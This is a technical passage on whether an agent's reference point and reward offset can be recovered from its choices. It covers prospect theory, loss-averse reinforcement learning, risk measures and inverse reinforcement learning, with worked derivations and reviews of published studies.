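Even a perfect version of this test would leave part of the question open. Suppose choices depend on Δ − goal through some function g. Now propose a different reference point, the goal minus $1. Choices also depend on Δ − (goal − 1), through a new function that is just g moved sideways by 1:

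g(Δ − goal) = g̃(Δ − (goal − 1)), where g̃(x) = g(x − 1).

Since the test allows g to have any shape, it also allows g̃. Both candidates produce the same map with the same parallel lines, so they pass or fail together. Rees-Jones and Wang acknowledge this in a footnote. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a displayed goal moves the reference point dollar for dollar, but it doesn't establish that the reference point equals the goal.

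To find the missing constant, an observer has to know something about the shape of g. If g is two straight lines, the lowest point of the dip is at the reference point, so the observer can find ρ from the curve. With λ = 2 and α = 0.6, the lowest point is about 0.35 above the reference point, so an observer who assumed straight lines would place ρ too high by that amount. Small stakes reduce this error, as before, but the common shifts and gambles would have to be finer than the ones in this experiment.

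### Locating the reference point from probabilities

Another approach uses prospect theory's decision weights instead of the kink. The 1992 version of the theory allows one weighting function for gains and another for losses. Werner and Zank (2019), in *A revealed reference point for prospect theory*, show that if the two functions differ, choices determine where gains end and losses begin.

They use the probability midpoint. The experimenter starts with two gambles over the same three outcomes that the agent finds equally good. The first gives the best outcome with probability α (here a probability, not the exponent from before), and the second gives it with a higher probability β. The experimenter then raises the first probability to β, at the expense of the middle outcome, and looks for the probability γ of the best outcome in the second gamble that makes the agent indifferent again. The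 steps from α to β and from β to γ are worth the same to the agent, so β is its midpoint between α and γ.

For an agent that takes probabilities at face value, the midpoint is the ordinary average. As a simple but unrealistic contrast, suppose an agent squares the probabilities of gains and takes those of losses at face value. Its midpoint between 0 and 0.5 is 0.35 when the outcomes are gains and 0.25 when they are losses. Replacing one gain with another, or one loss with another, doesn't change the midpoint, so an experimenter can find the reference point by working through the outcomes one by one and looking for where the midpoint changes.

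The method doesn't require outcomes to be amounts of money, or even numbers, and it works for an agent with no loss aversion. But it fails for the agent in the worked example, which has a pronounced kink but weights probabilities the same way for gains and losses, so its midpoints never change. How well the method works for real people depends on how much their weighting functions for gains and losses differ. Werner and Zank cite several studies that find a difference. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) describes the difference in most studies as relatively small, and a small difference would make the change in midpoints hard to detect.

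### Reference points that move with the payoffs

Baillon and colleagues compared six rules that people might use to set a reference point. In their experiment, 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova each made 70 choices between gambles with payoffs of up to a week's salary. The payoffs and probabilities varied so that the rules implied very different reference points. For example, one option might be an even chance of 100 or 0, and the other a 25% chance of 75 and a 75% chance of 25. The reference point would then be 25 for someone who measures from the largest amount they can be sure of getting, and 0 for someone who measures from their current position.

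Baillon and colleagues then fitted a full model with diminishing sensitivity, loss aversion, probability weighting and noise, and estimated how many people used each rule. Their estimates, and the reference point each rule would give in the choice between a sure Δ and an even chance of Δ + 2 or Δ − 1, are:

| Rule | Reference point in the worked example | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
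| Current position (status quo) | 0 | 30% |
| Largest guaranteed amount (MaxMin) | Δ | 30% |
| Smaller of the options' best payoffs (MinMax) | Δ | 10% |
| Most likely payoff | Δ | 1% |
| Each option's own average | Δ or Δ + 0.5 | 6% |
| Each option's own range of payoffs | the option itself | 20% |

Only the status quo stays fixed when the experimenter changes Δ. Under the other five rules, the reference point moves in step with the payoffs, so the agent makes the same choice at every Δ. For example, a MaxMin agent always has d = 0. It rejects the gamble at every Δ if λ = 3 and accepts it at every Δ if λ = 1.5, so there is no switching point in either case. If these estimates carry over to the worked example, shifting the payoffs would locate a fixed reference point for only about three people in ten.

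The shares depend on the model. When Baillon and colleagues left probability weighting out of the last two rules, the share of people who measured from an option's own range of payoffs fell to 10%, and the share who used MaxMin rose to 44%. In every version, the status quo and MaxMin together described 60% to 75% of people. The evidence for the status quo is indirect, because every payoff in the experiment was positive. People who measured from their current position therefore never faced a loss, and a kink at zero could not have affected their choices. The model assigned them to that rule because of how they treated gains.

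Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, likewise found that people use different reference points, most commonly the status quo. In their laboratory experiment, the next most common was the earnings the experimenter told participants to expect, and the least common was the average expected earnings of other participants.

An experimenter can still test some of the rules that move with the payoffs by shifting only part of each option. Rees-Jones and Wang work this out for people who measure each option against its own range of payoffs. With probability one half, the person gets Δ₂ whichever option they chose. Otherwise they get the option they chose, with Δ₁ added to its payoffs. This rule predicts that Δ₁ and Δ₂ affect the choice only through their difference, Δ₁ − Δ₂. But adding the same constant to every payoff raises both amounts equally and leaves the difference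 unchanged, so even this test gives no information about an offset.

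## How the answer depends on where gains and losses are counted in a sequence of rewards

The gambles in the last section paid out once. In reinforcement learning a reward arrives at every step, so an agent could apply its reference point to each reward, to the total at the end, or to the difference between what it received and what it expected. For example, three bus companies could have the same gain-loss function and the same λ, but the first tries to avoid any month with a loss, the second any year with a loss, and the third any month that falls short of its forecast. An offset can change the behavior of the first two companies but never that of the third.

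We can compare them using the last section's main example, in which the agent chooses between a sure c and an even chance of c + 2 or c − 1, where c is the offset. The agent has λ = 3, a gain-loss function made of two straight lines, and a reference point that stays at 0 whatever c is. If its choices change with c, we can infer something about the offset from them.

### Counting each reward

An agent that judges every reward as it arrives maximizes

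E[v(r₀ − ρ) + γv(r₁ − ρ) + γ²v(r₂ − ρ) + …].

An offset moves all the rewards by c while ρ stays fixed. In the example, the agent rejects the gamble when c is between −0.5 and 0.5 and accepts it otherwise, just as it did when the gamble paid out once. It decides the same way on every play because earlier rewards don't affect the comparison. An experimenter who knows the reward scale can therefore detect the offset and locate ρ with the methods of the last section. This still identifies only where losses begin on that scale, however many steps there are.

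The constant usually has to be inside v to affect behavior. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) considers a learner that transforms each reward and then subtracts a fixed level x₀ from the result. The learner maximizes the expected sum of these shifted values, so x₀ has no effect on its behavior unless the learner can end the episode.

### Counting the whole return

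An agent may instead care only about the total after H steps. Leaving out discounting for now, it maximizes

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where U is any increasing function. A loss-averse agent of this kind has U(x) = v(x − R), with a reference point R for the total.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example of how earlier rewards might affect a person's choice between a safe €50 and a risky option that sometimes pays €150 and sometimes nothing. They expect most people to take the risk if they have already collected €1,000, and to play safe if they have collected nothing. An agent that judged each reward separately could not behave this way, since the current options are the same in both cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a general version of this result, that if the discount factor is at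 least 0.5, no assignment of rewards to single steps can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utility functions of the return.

Suppose the agent in our example knows that it will face the same choice twice, and judges only the total. At c = 0.25, gambling both times gives a total of 4.5, 1.5 or −1.5, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. This is worth

¼ × 4.5 + ½ × 1.5 − ¼ × 3 × 1.5 = 0.75,

while taking the sure amount twice is worth 0.5. At c = −0.25, gambling twice is worth −0.75 and the sure amounts are worth −1.5. The agent therefore gambles at both levels. With a single play it refuses at both.

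The agent is more willing to gamble twice than once because a win on one play can make up for a loss on the other. It refuses a single play only if λ is above 2, and a pair of plays only if λ is above 3. With λ = 3 it is indifferent to the pair at c = 0 and prefers to gamble at every other value of c, so an observer who saw only pairs of plays would find no level at which it strictly refused. An observer who assumed that this agent judged each play separately would underestimate its loss aversion.

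### Why one horizon is not enough

Adding c to each of H rewards raises their total by Hc. An agent with rewards r and utility U(x), where x is the total, therefore makes the same choices as one with rewards r + c and utility U(x − Hc). For example, if a company judges its profit over 12 months, subtracting 5 from each month's reward lowers every total by 60, and lowering the reference point R by 60 cancels this exactly.

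Prospect theory's decision weights don't determine whether a shift of Hc belongs to the outcome or to the reference point. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) applies the full theory to the return, with separate weights for gains and losses and the boundary between them at 0. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the reference point as an explicit parameter. In both cases, only the difference between the outcome and the reference point matters, so the shift can be assigned to either one.

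If the agent discounts rewards and continues forever, the offset raises the total by c/(1−γ) instead of Hc, and shifting U by that amount again hides the offset. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) give the agent a "stock", a starting amount c₀ to which it adds its rewards, and let it maximize the expected utility of c₀ plus the return. An offset then has the same effect as a larger starting stock. The agent must also observe its stock, because the best action may depend on it. In one demonstration, a single trained agent plays the video game Pong and reaches different target scores depending on its starting stock.

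Randomness is necessary too. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every action has only one possible result, U does not affect behavior, since any increasing function favors the largest total. Even when results are random and the observer already knows the rewards, they find that the policy usually fits a range of utility functions. Demonstrations from several environments narrow the range. Recovering an unknown offset is part of the harder problem of learning both the reward and the utility, which they mention but leave open.

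### What several horizons add

Suppose the observer sees the same agent at two horizons, H and H′, and the agent uses the same U at both. To hide an offset of c per step, U must shift by Hc at the first horizon and by H′c at the second. One function can't usually satisfy both requirements, so the observer can usually distinguish the rewards with the offset from those without it.

In our own worked example, a noisy agent whose felt value has a kink at a total of R chooses between a sure amount s and a gamble around it, either once or as a package of two plays. As s rises, the felt value of the sure total rises with slope λ until the total reaches R, and with slope 1 afterward. The gamble's felt value rises at a rate between these two slopes. The gamble's advantage is therefore smallest when the sure total equals R, so at s = R for one play and s = R/2 for two.

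The observer writes every reward with an unknown offset c added, so they see the two lowest points at R + c and R/2 + c. If these are 10 and 7, then R = 6 and c = 4, so a reward the observer writes as 4 leaves the agent's total unchanged.

This is more than an observer can learn from an agent that judges each reward separately, since we could always replace r with r + c and ρ with ρ + c without changing that agent's behavior. Here the rewards add up, so a reward of zero is the one that leaves the agent exactly as far from its reference point as it was before.

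The assumption that U stays the same is the weak point. A company that judges its yearly profit may well have a yearly target, which may double when its accounts cover two years. If R = Hρ, both lowest points are at ρ + c, so the observer learns only that sum. Two lowest points at 10 would fit both a company with a monthly target of 10 and no offset and a company with a fixed target of 0 and an offset of 10.

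### The linear-or-exponential condition

Some utility functions hide the offset at every horizon even if they stay the same. To find them, suppose the observer's alternative, with rewards r + c and a shifted utility, fits at horizon H. At horizon H′ its totals are higher by a further d = (H′ − H)c, so it ranks gambles by the average of U(x + d), whereas the real agent ranks them by the average of U(x). Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The alternative therefore survives only if

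U(x + d) = A(d)U(x) + B(d), with A(d) > 0.

The rest of the derivation is ours, and assumes that U is smooth and that the condition holds for every d. Differentiating with respect to x removes B:

U′(x + d) = A(d)U′(x).

Setting x = 0 gives A(d) = U′(d)/U′(0), and so

U′(x + d)U′(0) = U′(x)U′(d).

Now differentiate with respect to d and set d = 0:

U″(x) = kU′(x), where k = U″(0)/U′(0).

If k = 0, U is a straight line. Otherwise, U is an exponential, U(x) = a + be^(kx). Raising every total by d adds a constant to U in the first case and multiplies the be^(kx) term by e^(kd) in the second, so the ranking stays the same in both cases.

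A loss-averse agent's U isn't smooth, because it has a kink at R, but the kink itself shows that U fails the condition. U(x + d) has its kink at R − d, while multiplying U(x) by a number and adding a constant leaves the kink at R. The two functions therefore lead to different choices for any d other than 0, provided the agent faces gambles around both points.

Utilities with a repeating pattern are an exception. Horizons are whole numbers, so d is always a multiple of c, and if U is a rising line with a ripple that repeats every 3 units, an offset of 3 stays hidden at every horizon. A function with a single kink doesn't repeat like this. Noise can make the offset detectable even when U is exponential. If the agent compares expected utilities with noise of a fixed, known size, the factor e^(kd) changes how often it picks each option, which the observer can see.

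The same pair of functions turns up in a question about planning. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives an agent can optimize exactly by working backward one step at a time, without keeping track of past rewards. They show that such an objective must have a "translation property": if the agent prefers one distribution of returns to another, adding the same constant to both must never reverse the preference. Their proof considers an even chance of 0 or h and the sure amount φ(h) that is equally good. The two must remain equally good after any common shift, so

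½U(x) + ½U(x + h) = U(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating this twice with respect to h shows, again, that U″ is proportional to U′. Among continuous objectives, only the linear and exponential ones pass. The result is closely related to the constant absolute risk property in decision theory, which *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* describes as necessary and sufficient for a linear or exponential utility, given some regularity conditions.

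Past winnings and an offset both add a constant to every total the agent might end up with, so an agent that can ignore past winnings will also fail to reveal the offset. Marthe and colleagues point out that with discounting, an exponential objective no longer allows the usual step-by-step calculation. But it still hides the offset, because an offset of c per step adds the same constant, c/(1−γ), to the total for every course of events.

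### Counting surprises

Temporal-difference learning works with a different quantity. After each step, the agent calculates the reward plus the discounted estimate of what comes next, minus the estimate it held before. The difference is the temporal-difference error, and a positive error means that things went better than expected. An ordinary learner raises or lowers its estimate in proportion to the error. Shen and colleagues pass the error through a gain-loss function first:

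Q ← Q + η[v(r + γ max Q′ − Q) − v₀].

Here η is a learning rate, max Q′ is the value of the best action in the next state, and v₀ is a constant called the acceptance level. They show that the estimates settle, under standard conditions on learning and exploration, where

E[v(r + γ max Q′ − Q)] = v₀.

The simplest version, which Shen and colleagues credit to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, with κ between −1 and 1. In our terms λ = (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), so if κ = ½, then λ = 3 and a bad surprise lowers an estimate three times as much as an equally large good surprise raises it. More elaborate versions use prospect theory's curved function. Because v acts on the whole error, it distorts the effect of probabilities as well as rewards, so Shen and colleagues can imitate probability weighting without a separate weighting function.

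With v₀ = 0, the agent values a sure c at c. For the gamble, it needs an estimate m at which good and bad surprises balance:

½(c + 2 − m) = ½ × 3 × (m − c + 1).

The solution is m = c − 0.25. The good surprise is then 2.25, which is three times the bad surprise of 0.75. The gamble is worth 0.25 less than the sure amount at every c, so the agent always rejects it. For other values of λ, the gamble is worth c + (2 − λ)/(1 + λ), so an agent with λ = 1.5 accepts it at every c. An observer can still learn λ by changing the sizes of the win and the loss, but shifting the payoffs doesn't help locate a zero.

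The same holds in longer tasks, as a short proof of our own shows. Suppose Q solves the equation for rewards r. For rewards r + c, try Q + c/(1−γ). The new temporal-difference error is

(r + c) + γ(max Q′ + c/(1−γ)) − (Q + c/(1−γ)) = r + γ max Q′ − Q + c − (1−γ)c/(1−γ) = r + γ max Q′ − Q.

The error is unchanged, so v of the error is also unchanged and the equation still holds. Under the conditions that Shen and colleagues assume, the solution is unique, so every action value rises by c/(1−γ), as *Relative Value Learning* shows for an expected-return agent. The agent keeps the same policy whether or not it chooses with noise. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of v, so in a task that never ends, an offset can't be detected from the agent's behavior, however steep v is for losses. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, each action value rises by c times the number of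 steps left, and the policy is again unchanged.

A reference point inside v disappears in the same way. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* applies its gain-loss function, reference point included, to temporal-difference errors. Replacing v(x) by v(x − ρ) turns the error into

(r − ρ) + γ max Q′ − Q,

which is what the agent would calculate if every reward were lower by ρ. Its action values fall by ρ/(1−γ) and its behavior stays the same. A program that tried to estimate this ρ from the agent's settled behavior, with v₀ fixed, would find that all values fit equally well. The kink is always at the outcome the agent expected, whatever number stands for that outcome.

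This result applies only when the agent cannot end the episode and its estimates have settled. If the agent can end the episode, an offset affects when it stops, as it does for an agent without loss aversion. An offset may also change the agent's choices before its estimates settle. Shen and colleagues' algorithm starts every estimate at 0, so an agent with an offset of 1 and γ = 0.9 learns like one without an offset whose estimates all start at −10. An offset can affect an ordinary learner's early choices in the same way, and an observer could use those choices to find the offset only by knowing where the estimates started.

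### Why the acceptance level still matters

It is tempting to treat v₀ as one more constant that the action values absorb, but it affects choices. Take v₀ = 1 in the example. The agent's estimate for a sure c must now leave a surprise of 1 every time, so it settles at c − 1. For the gamble,

½(c + 2 − m) + ½ × 3 × (c − 1 − m) = 1,

which gives m = c − 0.75. The gamble is now better by 0.25, and the agent accepts it at every c. The switch comes at v₀ = 0.5. At v₀ = 2, both outcomes of the gamble are good surprises, and the agent prefers it by 0.5, as an expected-return agent would.

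With v₀ = 0, a fully expected outcome is at the kink, so even a tiny gamble has one outcome on each side of it. With v₀ = 1, an expected outcome is 1 above the kink, so small gambles stay on the gain side. Changing v₀ therefore changes which part of the gain-loss function the agent uses, whereas an offset c leaves every error unchanged. If the scale is known, an observer could measure the distance from the kink to an expected outcome by trying gambles of different sizes. That distance is the same for every c, so the observer could not use it to find the reward's zero point.

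This also means that a reference point can enter indirectly. Suppose a modeler puts ρ inside v and then resets v₀ to v(−ρ), so that a sure reward still counts at face value. Any change in the agent's choices then comes from the new acceptance level. When Shen and colleagues fitted their model to people's choices, they set this level to 0.

### Risk measures that ignore constants

Surprise counting belongs to a larger class of objectives that hide an offset by definition. Write M(X) for the value an agent places on an uncertain outcome X. M is translation-invariant if

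M(X + y) = M(X) + y for every constant y.

Shen and colleagues justify this by noting that a sure amount involves no risk, so it should pass through the evaluation unchanged. The condition has a practical meaning in finance, where a risk measure may be the amount of cash needed to make a position acceptable. Someone who already holds an extra $100 needs $100 less. Coherent risk measures satisfy this condition and others, some of which reward spreading money over several investments.

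The average of the worst half of outcomes is a simple translation-invariant objective. An agent that maximizes it values the gamble at c − 1, so it prefers the sure c at every c. The exponential objective is also translation-invariant if we convert it into a sure amount, (1/k) log E[e^(kX)].

When gains and losses are counted as temporal differences, M(X) is the value of m that solves E[v(X − m)] = v₀. Adding a constant y to X therefore raises M(X) by y, because X − m stays the same when X and m both rise by y.

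For a sequence of rewards, the agent can apply such a measure at every step, so that state values satisfy V(s) = max M(r + γV(s′)), where the maximum is over actions. Kose and Ruszczynski (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, develop learning methods for objectives of this kind and try them on a transportation problem. By our derivation, adding c to every reward and c/(1−γ) to every state value gives

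M(r + c + γV(s′) + γc/(1−γ)) = M(r + γV(s′)) + c/(1−γ),

so the equation holds again with every action raised by the same amount. An agent can be extremely cautious and still reveal nothing about its offset. Caution helps an observer only if it depends on how far outcomes are from some fixed level.

### Prospect theory at every step

Another family of models looks similar but behaves differently. It applies v to the reward plus the value of everything that follows, without subtracting the earlier estimate:

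V(s) = max E[v(r + γV(s′) − ρ)].

Lin's 2013 thesis, *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, developed such nested recursions, using decision weights instead of the plain average. A later thesis, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, gives a framework for similar recursions. Both kinds let an agent plan backward step by step. Prashanth and colleagues give up this ability by applying prospect theory to the return as a whole.

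An offset matters here because it moves reward plus future value relative to ρ. On the last step, our agent rejects the gamble for c between −0.5 and 0.5, as before. If a sure, undiscounted reward of c follows the gamble, the future is worth v(c), and the agent rejects the gamble when c + v(c) is within 0.5 of zero. This sum is 2c for positive c and 4c for negative c, so the agent rejects the gamble for c between −0.125 and 0.25. An agent that counted gains and losses on the whole return would reject it for c between −0.25 and 0.25. The nested agent's range is lopsided because it counts a future loss as a loss once when it arrives and again as part of the earlier step.

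Because of this repeated counting, an offset can determine whether the calculated value is finite. With λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 forever is worth 2. After an offset of −2, the reward is −1 forever, and the calculated value goes from −3 to −7.5 to −14.25 and falls without limit, because each extra step halves the future loss and then triples it.

Modelers may avoid the problem by ruling out losses. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) uses a nested recursion for two people who must move around each other. It sets the reference point to 0 "without loss of generality", and its proof that the values converge requires every reward to be at least 1. Setting the reference point to 0 is only a choice of notation by itself, but combined with the minimum reward it assumes that nobody ever experiences a loss, so choices can't reveal the kink.

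Diminishing sensitivity still makes the offset affect choices in such a model. With an exponent of ½, an agent on its last step is indifferent between a sure 4 and an even chance of 1 or 9, since both are worth 2. An offset of 16 changes the options to a sure 20, worth 4.47, and an even chance of 17 or 25, worth 4.56, so the agent gambles.

A learner can also estimate payoffs without prospect theory and apply it only when choosing. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), a paper on repeated games, agents estimate the payoffs of their strategies by ordinary learning and then pick the strategy with the best prospect-theoretic value. Adding a constant c to every reward shifts the long-run estimates by c/(1−γ), or 10c when γ = 0.9. If the reference point is fixed, a small change per step can therefore turn every prospect from a gain into a loss.

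The table compares the objectives for an agent that can't stop early and has finished learning. Asterisks mark results we derived above.

| What the agent counts | Objective | Effect of an offset c | Is the offset visible? | Sure c, or an even chance of c + 2 or c − 1 (λ = 3, reference point 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward | E[Σ γᵗ v(rₜ − ρ)] | Moves each reward relative to ρ | Yes, on a known reward scale | Rejects the gamble for c between −0.5 and 0.5 |
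| The whole return | E[U(r₁ + … + r_H)] | Adds Hc to every total | Not at one horizon. Yes at several if U stays the same, unless U is linear, exponential or repeating* | Rejects one play at c = 0.25 and c = −0.25 but accepts two* |
| Temporal-difference errors | E[v(r + γ max Q′ − Q)] = v₀ | Adds c/(1−γ) to every action value* | No* | Rejects at every c if v₀ = 0* |
| A translation-invariant risk measure | V = max M(r + γV′) | Adds c/(1−γ) to every state value* | No | Rejects at every c if M is the average of the worst half |
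| Reward plus future value | V = max E[v(r + γV′ − ρ)] | Moves reward plus future value relative to ρ | Yes, on a known reward scale* | Rejects between −0.5 and 0.5 on the last step, and between −0.125 and 0.25 if a sure c follows* |

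## What prospect-theoretic inverse reinforcement learning has recovered so far

An observer who knows the reward scale can, in theory, locate the reference point of an agent that measures gains and losses on each reward or on its total reward. Several research groups have written programs that infer the preferences of risk-sensitive agents from their behavior. They mostly test these programs on simulated agents, whose true parameters they know.

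None of the four prospect-theoretic studies below reports an estimated reference point. Three set it to zero before fitting, and the fourth includes it in a formula but gives no value for it. Setting it to zero can be just a choice of notation or a strong assumption about the agent. The studies also tend to report how well the fitted model reproduces the agent's behavior, which it can do very well even when its parameters are wrong.

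### Matching an agent's policy

Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar wrote one of the early programs of this kind, and the journal version of their paper, *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2019. Their agent passes its temporal-difference errors through a gain-loss function, like the learner that Shen and colleagues studied. The observer knows the rewards, the discount factor and how noisy the agent's choices are. What remains is to find four numbers, a multiplier and an exponent for each side of the function:

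v(x) = k₊x^ζ₊ for gains, and v(x) = −k₋(−x)^ζ₋ for losses.

The program starts with a guess at the four numbers, works out how an agent with those numbers would behave, and calculates how likely the observed actions would be. It then changes the numbers in the direction that raises this likelihood fastest. This requires calculating how each action value responds to a small change in each number. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these responses solve an equation much like the one for the action values, so the program can find them by the same kind of repeated calculation. Because a power function with an exponent below 1 is infinitely steep at the reference point, the two also tried a modified function that keeps nearly the same shape but has a finite slope there.

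Ratliff and Mazumdar ran the test in a grid world, a small map of squares on which the agent can move in eight directions. A move goes in the intended direction 93% of the time and in each of the other seven 1% of the time. Two kinds of square trap the agent, one with a reward of +1 and the other with −1. All other squares have a reward of +0.1 or −0.1. They simulated agents with five styles of behavior, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and gave the program 1,000 trajectories from each.

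The measure of success was total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions. Averaged over the squares, the distance between the learned and true policies was between 0.010 and 0.047, or about 1 to 5 percentage points. Each learned policy also had the same most likely path as the agent.

The behavior matches closely, but the paper doesn't report the recovered multipliers and exponents, which could be wrong despite the match. With an acceptance level of 0, the agent's action values settle where the average of v over its temporal-difference errors is zero. Doubling both k₊ and k₋ doubles that average, so it stays at zero. An agent with k₋ = 5 and k₊ = 1 therefore behaves exactly like one with k₋ = 10 and k₊ = 2, and even unlimited data would give only the ratio of the two multipliers.

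In a second experiment with a similar result, Ratliff and Mazumdar generated 10,000 samples from an agent with the ordinary power function and fitted both versions of the function to them. Both fits came within 0.015 of the agent's policy, which they think is probably because the two versions have the same underlying shape. This is reassuring if we want to predict the agent, but we can't infer from a distance of 0.015 which function the agent used.

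In all these experiments, the reference point and the acceptance level were zero, and the paper ends by listing how to estimate them as an open question. A better algorithm won't help find the reference point if this agent's task never ends and the acceptance level is known, because every reference point then fits the agent's settled behavior equally well, as the last section showed.

### When a reference point of zero is only notation

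An observer who doesn't know the rewards can always choose their offset so that the reference point ρ is 0, as in the payroll example. There is only one offset, so once it is chosen, any further condition on the level of the rewards is an assumption about the agent.

Suppose the bus company, with rewards of 6, 1 and 0, regards any month below 3 as a loss. An observer who puts the reference point at zero should write the rewards as 3, −2 and −3. An observer who makes replacement the anchor action, with a reward of zero, should leave the rewards at 6, 1 and 0 and put the reference point at 3. Either is fine. A program that sets both the anchor and the reference point to zero treats replacing an engine as neither a gain nor a loss, when the company sees it as a loss of 3.

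Researchers have been widening the choice of normalizations for agents without loss aversion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers rewards under a broad class of linear conditions on the rewards in each state, including anchor actions as a special case. For a loss-averse agent, fixing the level of the rewards is safe only if the program leaves the reference point free.

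Driving data provide an example of how a prospect-theoretic model can end up with no outcomes counted as losses. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) studied drivers about to enter a roundabout, who could either pull out in front of an approaching car or wait. They had recordings of 67 such encounters and fitted their model in two steps. First, they used stretches of driving that involved no such decision to learn how much weight drivers give to four features: keeping up with traffic, gentle acceleration, gentle changes in acceleration, and safety. The weighted sum of these features is the driver's utility. Then they calculated the utility of waiting, of pulling out successfully and of having to brake, set the reference utility to 0, and fitted prospect theory to the drivers' decisions.

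The fitted model predicted 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 82% for a rule based on which car would reach the crossing point first. Sun and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.98 for gains and a probability weighting parameter of 0.67, which means drivers overweight unlikely events. They did not estimate λ, because their formula treats every outcome as a gain, so λ drops out.

The drivers' behavior doesn't support treating every outcome as a gain. The first step treats drivers as noisy expected-return agents, whose behavior doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. Sun and colleagues could therefore have subtracted a constant from one of their features at every moment and learned the same weights. With a large enough constant, every outcome in the second step would have been a loss. Their model has no losses because they wrote the features as exponentials, which are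 always positive. The speed feature, for instance, would reach zero only if the car's speed were infinitely far from that of the traffic.

The good predictions don't support the choice of zero either. With an exponent of 0.98, the gain-loss function is almost a straight line for gains, so raising every utility by a constant would hardly change what the model predicts.

A later study by Liting Sun, Masayoshi Tomizuka and Ran Tian sets the reference point to zero "without loss of generality". In its experiment, two simulated people move around each other as they leave a room by different doors. From 100 demonstrations, the program had to learn 25 navigation rewards for each person and how strongly each distorts probabilities. It also had to infer how many steps ahead each person reasons about the other, which it did correctly 86% of the time for one and 92% for the other.

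As the last section explained, the generality is lost once every reward must also be at least 1. Tian and colleagues need this minimum because their agents repeatedly apply the function x^α to the reward plus the discounted future value. The slope of x^α is αx^(α−1), which is at most α when x is 1 or more but grows without limit as x approaches 0. With a minimum reward of 1, each iteration shrinks any error, so the values converge.

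As a result, the worst possible outcome in the room, a collision, has a reward of 1, which the model treats as a small gain.

Tian and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.88 between the learned and true rewards, compared with 0.54 for a program that ignored both risk attitudes and limited reasoning. The correlation would be the same if every learned reward were 100 too high, so it isn't evidence about the zero point. They also report the percentage error of each parameter, which is more relevant because a wrong level would increase it. Diminishing sensitivity makes the level of the rewards affect behavior in this model, so the program could learn that level, but only relative to a reference point and an exponent that it already had.

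### Risk measures that make the normalization harmless

Another group of methods describes caution with coherent risk measures, which have no reference point. According to Lazzati and Metelli, this work began in 2017, when Majumdar, Singh and colleagues studied agents that follow such a measure, with known and unknown rewards. Their environments were simpler than those of ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent's actions did not affect the chance events. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extended the method to nested stages of planning in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017).

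Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, identify the costs and the risk measure together. Their observer starts with a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, and can design the environments in which the agent acts. They prove that any two candidates have different best actions in some environment. If the observer keeps testing the agent in randomly chosen environments, its confidence in the true candidate approaches certainty. The result also covers long-running tasks in which the discount factor is unknown.

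A small example shows how an environment can separate two attitudes to risk. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of a cost of 0.5, another has a 20% chance of a cost of 1, and both otherwise have zero cost. An agent that minimizes its average cost over the worst half of outcomes compares 0.5 with 0.4 and chooses the second action. An agent that minimizes its average cost over the worst fifth compares 0.5 with 1 and chooses the first. Separating them requires at least three different costs, because with only two, every agent of this kind would choose the action with the smaller chance of the higher cost.

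Cheng and colleagues scale the costs so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They call this "harmless", and it is, because coherent risk measures are translation-invariant. So a method can learn an agent's costs and its caution from the same behavior and still learn nothing about where its zero point is.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows another way a zero can enter a result. Its program learns a probability distribution for each reward, not just a single number. It looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns are at least as good as those of the program's own policy at every level, not only on average. The researchers choose the risk measure in advance and assume that it passes constants through.

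Adding a constant to every reward raises the demonstrator's returns and the program's returns by the same amount, provided that they cover the same number of steps, so the comparison between them doesn't change. However, the program is also penalized for learning rewards that are far from a prior, usually a standard normal distribution, which is centered on zero. When the learned distributions are normal too, the penalty includes half the square of each reward's mean. Among reward functions that differ only by a constant, the penalty is therefore smallest for the one whose means average to zero, so the definite zero that the program reports comes from the prior.

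Wu and colleagues applied the program to 159 sequences of behavior from mice exploring an arena and compared the learned rewards with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical related to reward. The correlation between the means was about 0.3, which is fairly weak support for the relative sizes of the learned rewards. It doesn't test their zero point, because adding a constant to every learned reward wouldn't change the correlation. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique true reward.

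### Learning the utility when the reward is known

For an agent that judges its total return, Lazzati and Metelli give the observer the rewards, so the program has to learn only the utility function U. This avoids the problem of the reward's zero and the harder task of recovering the rewards and U together.

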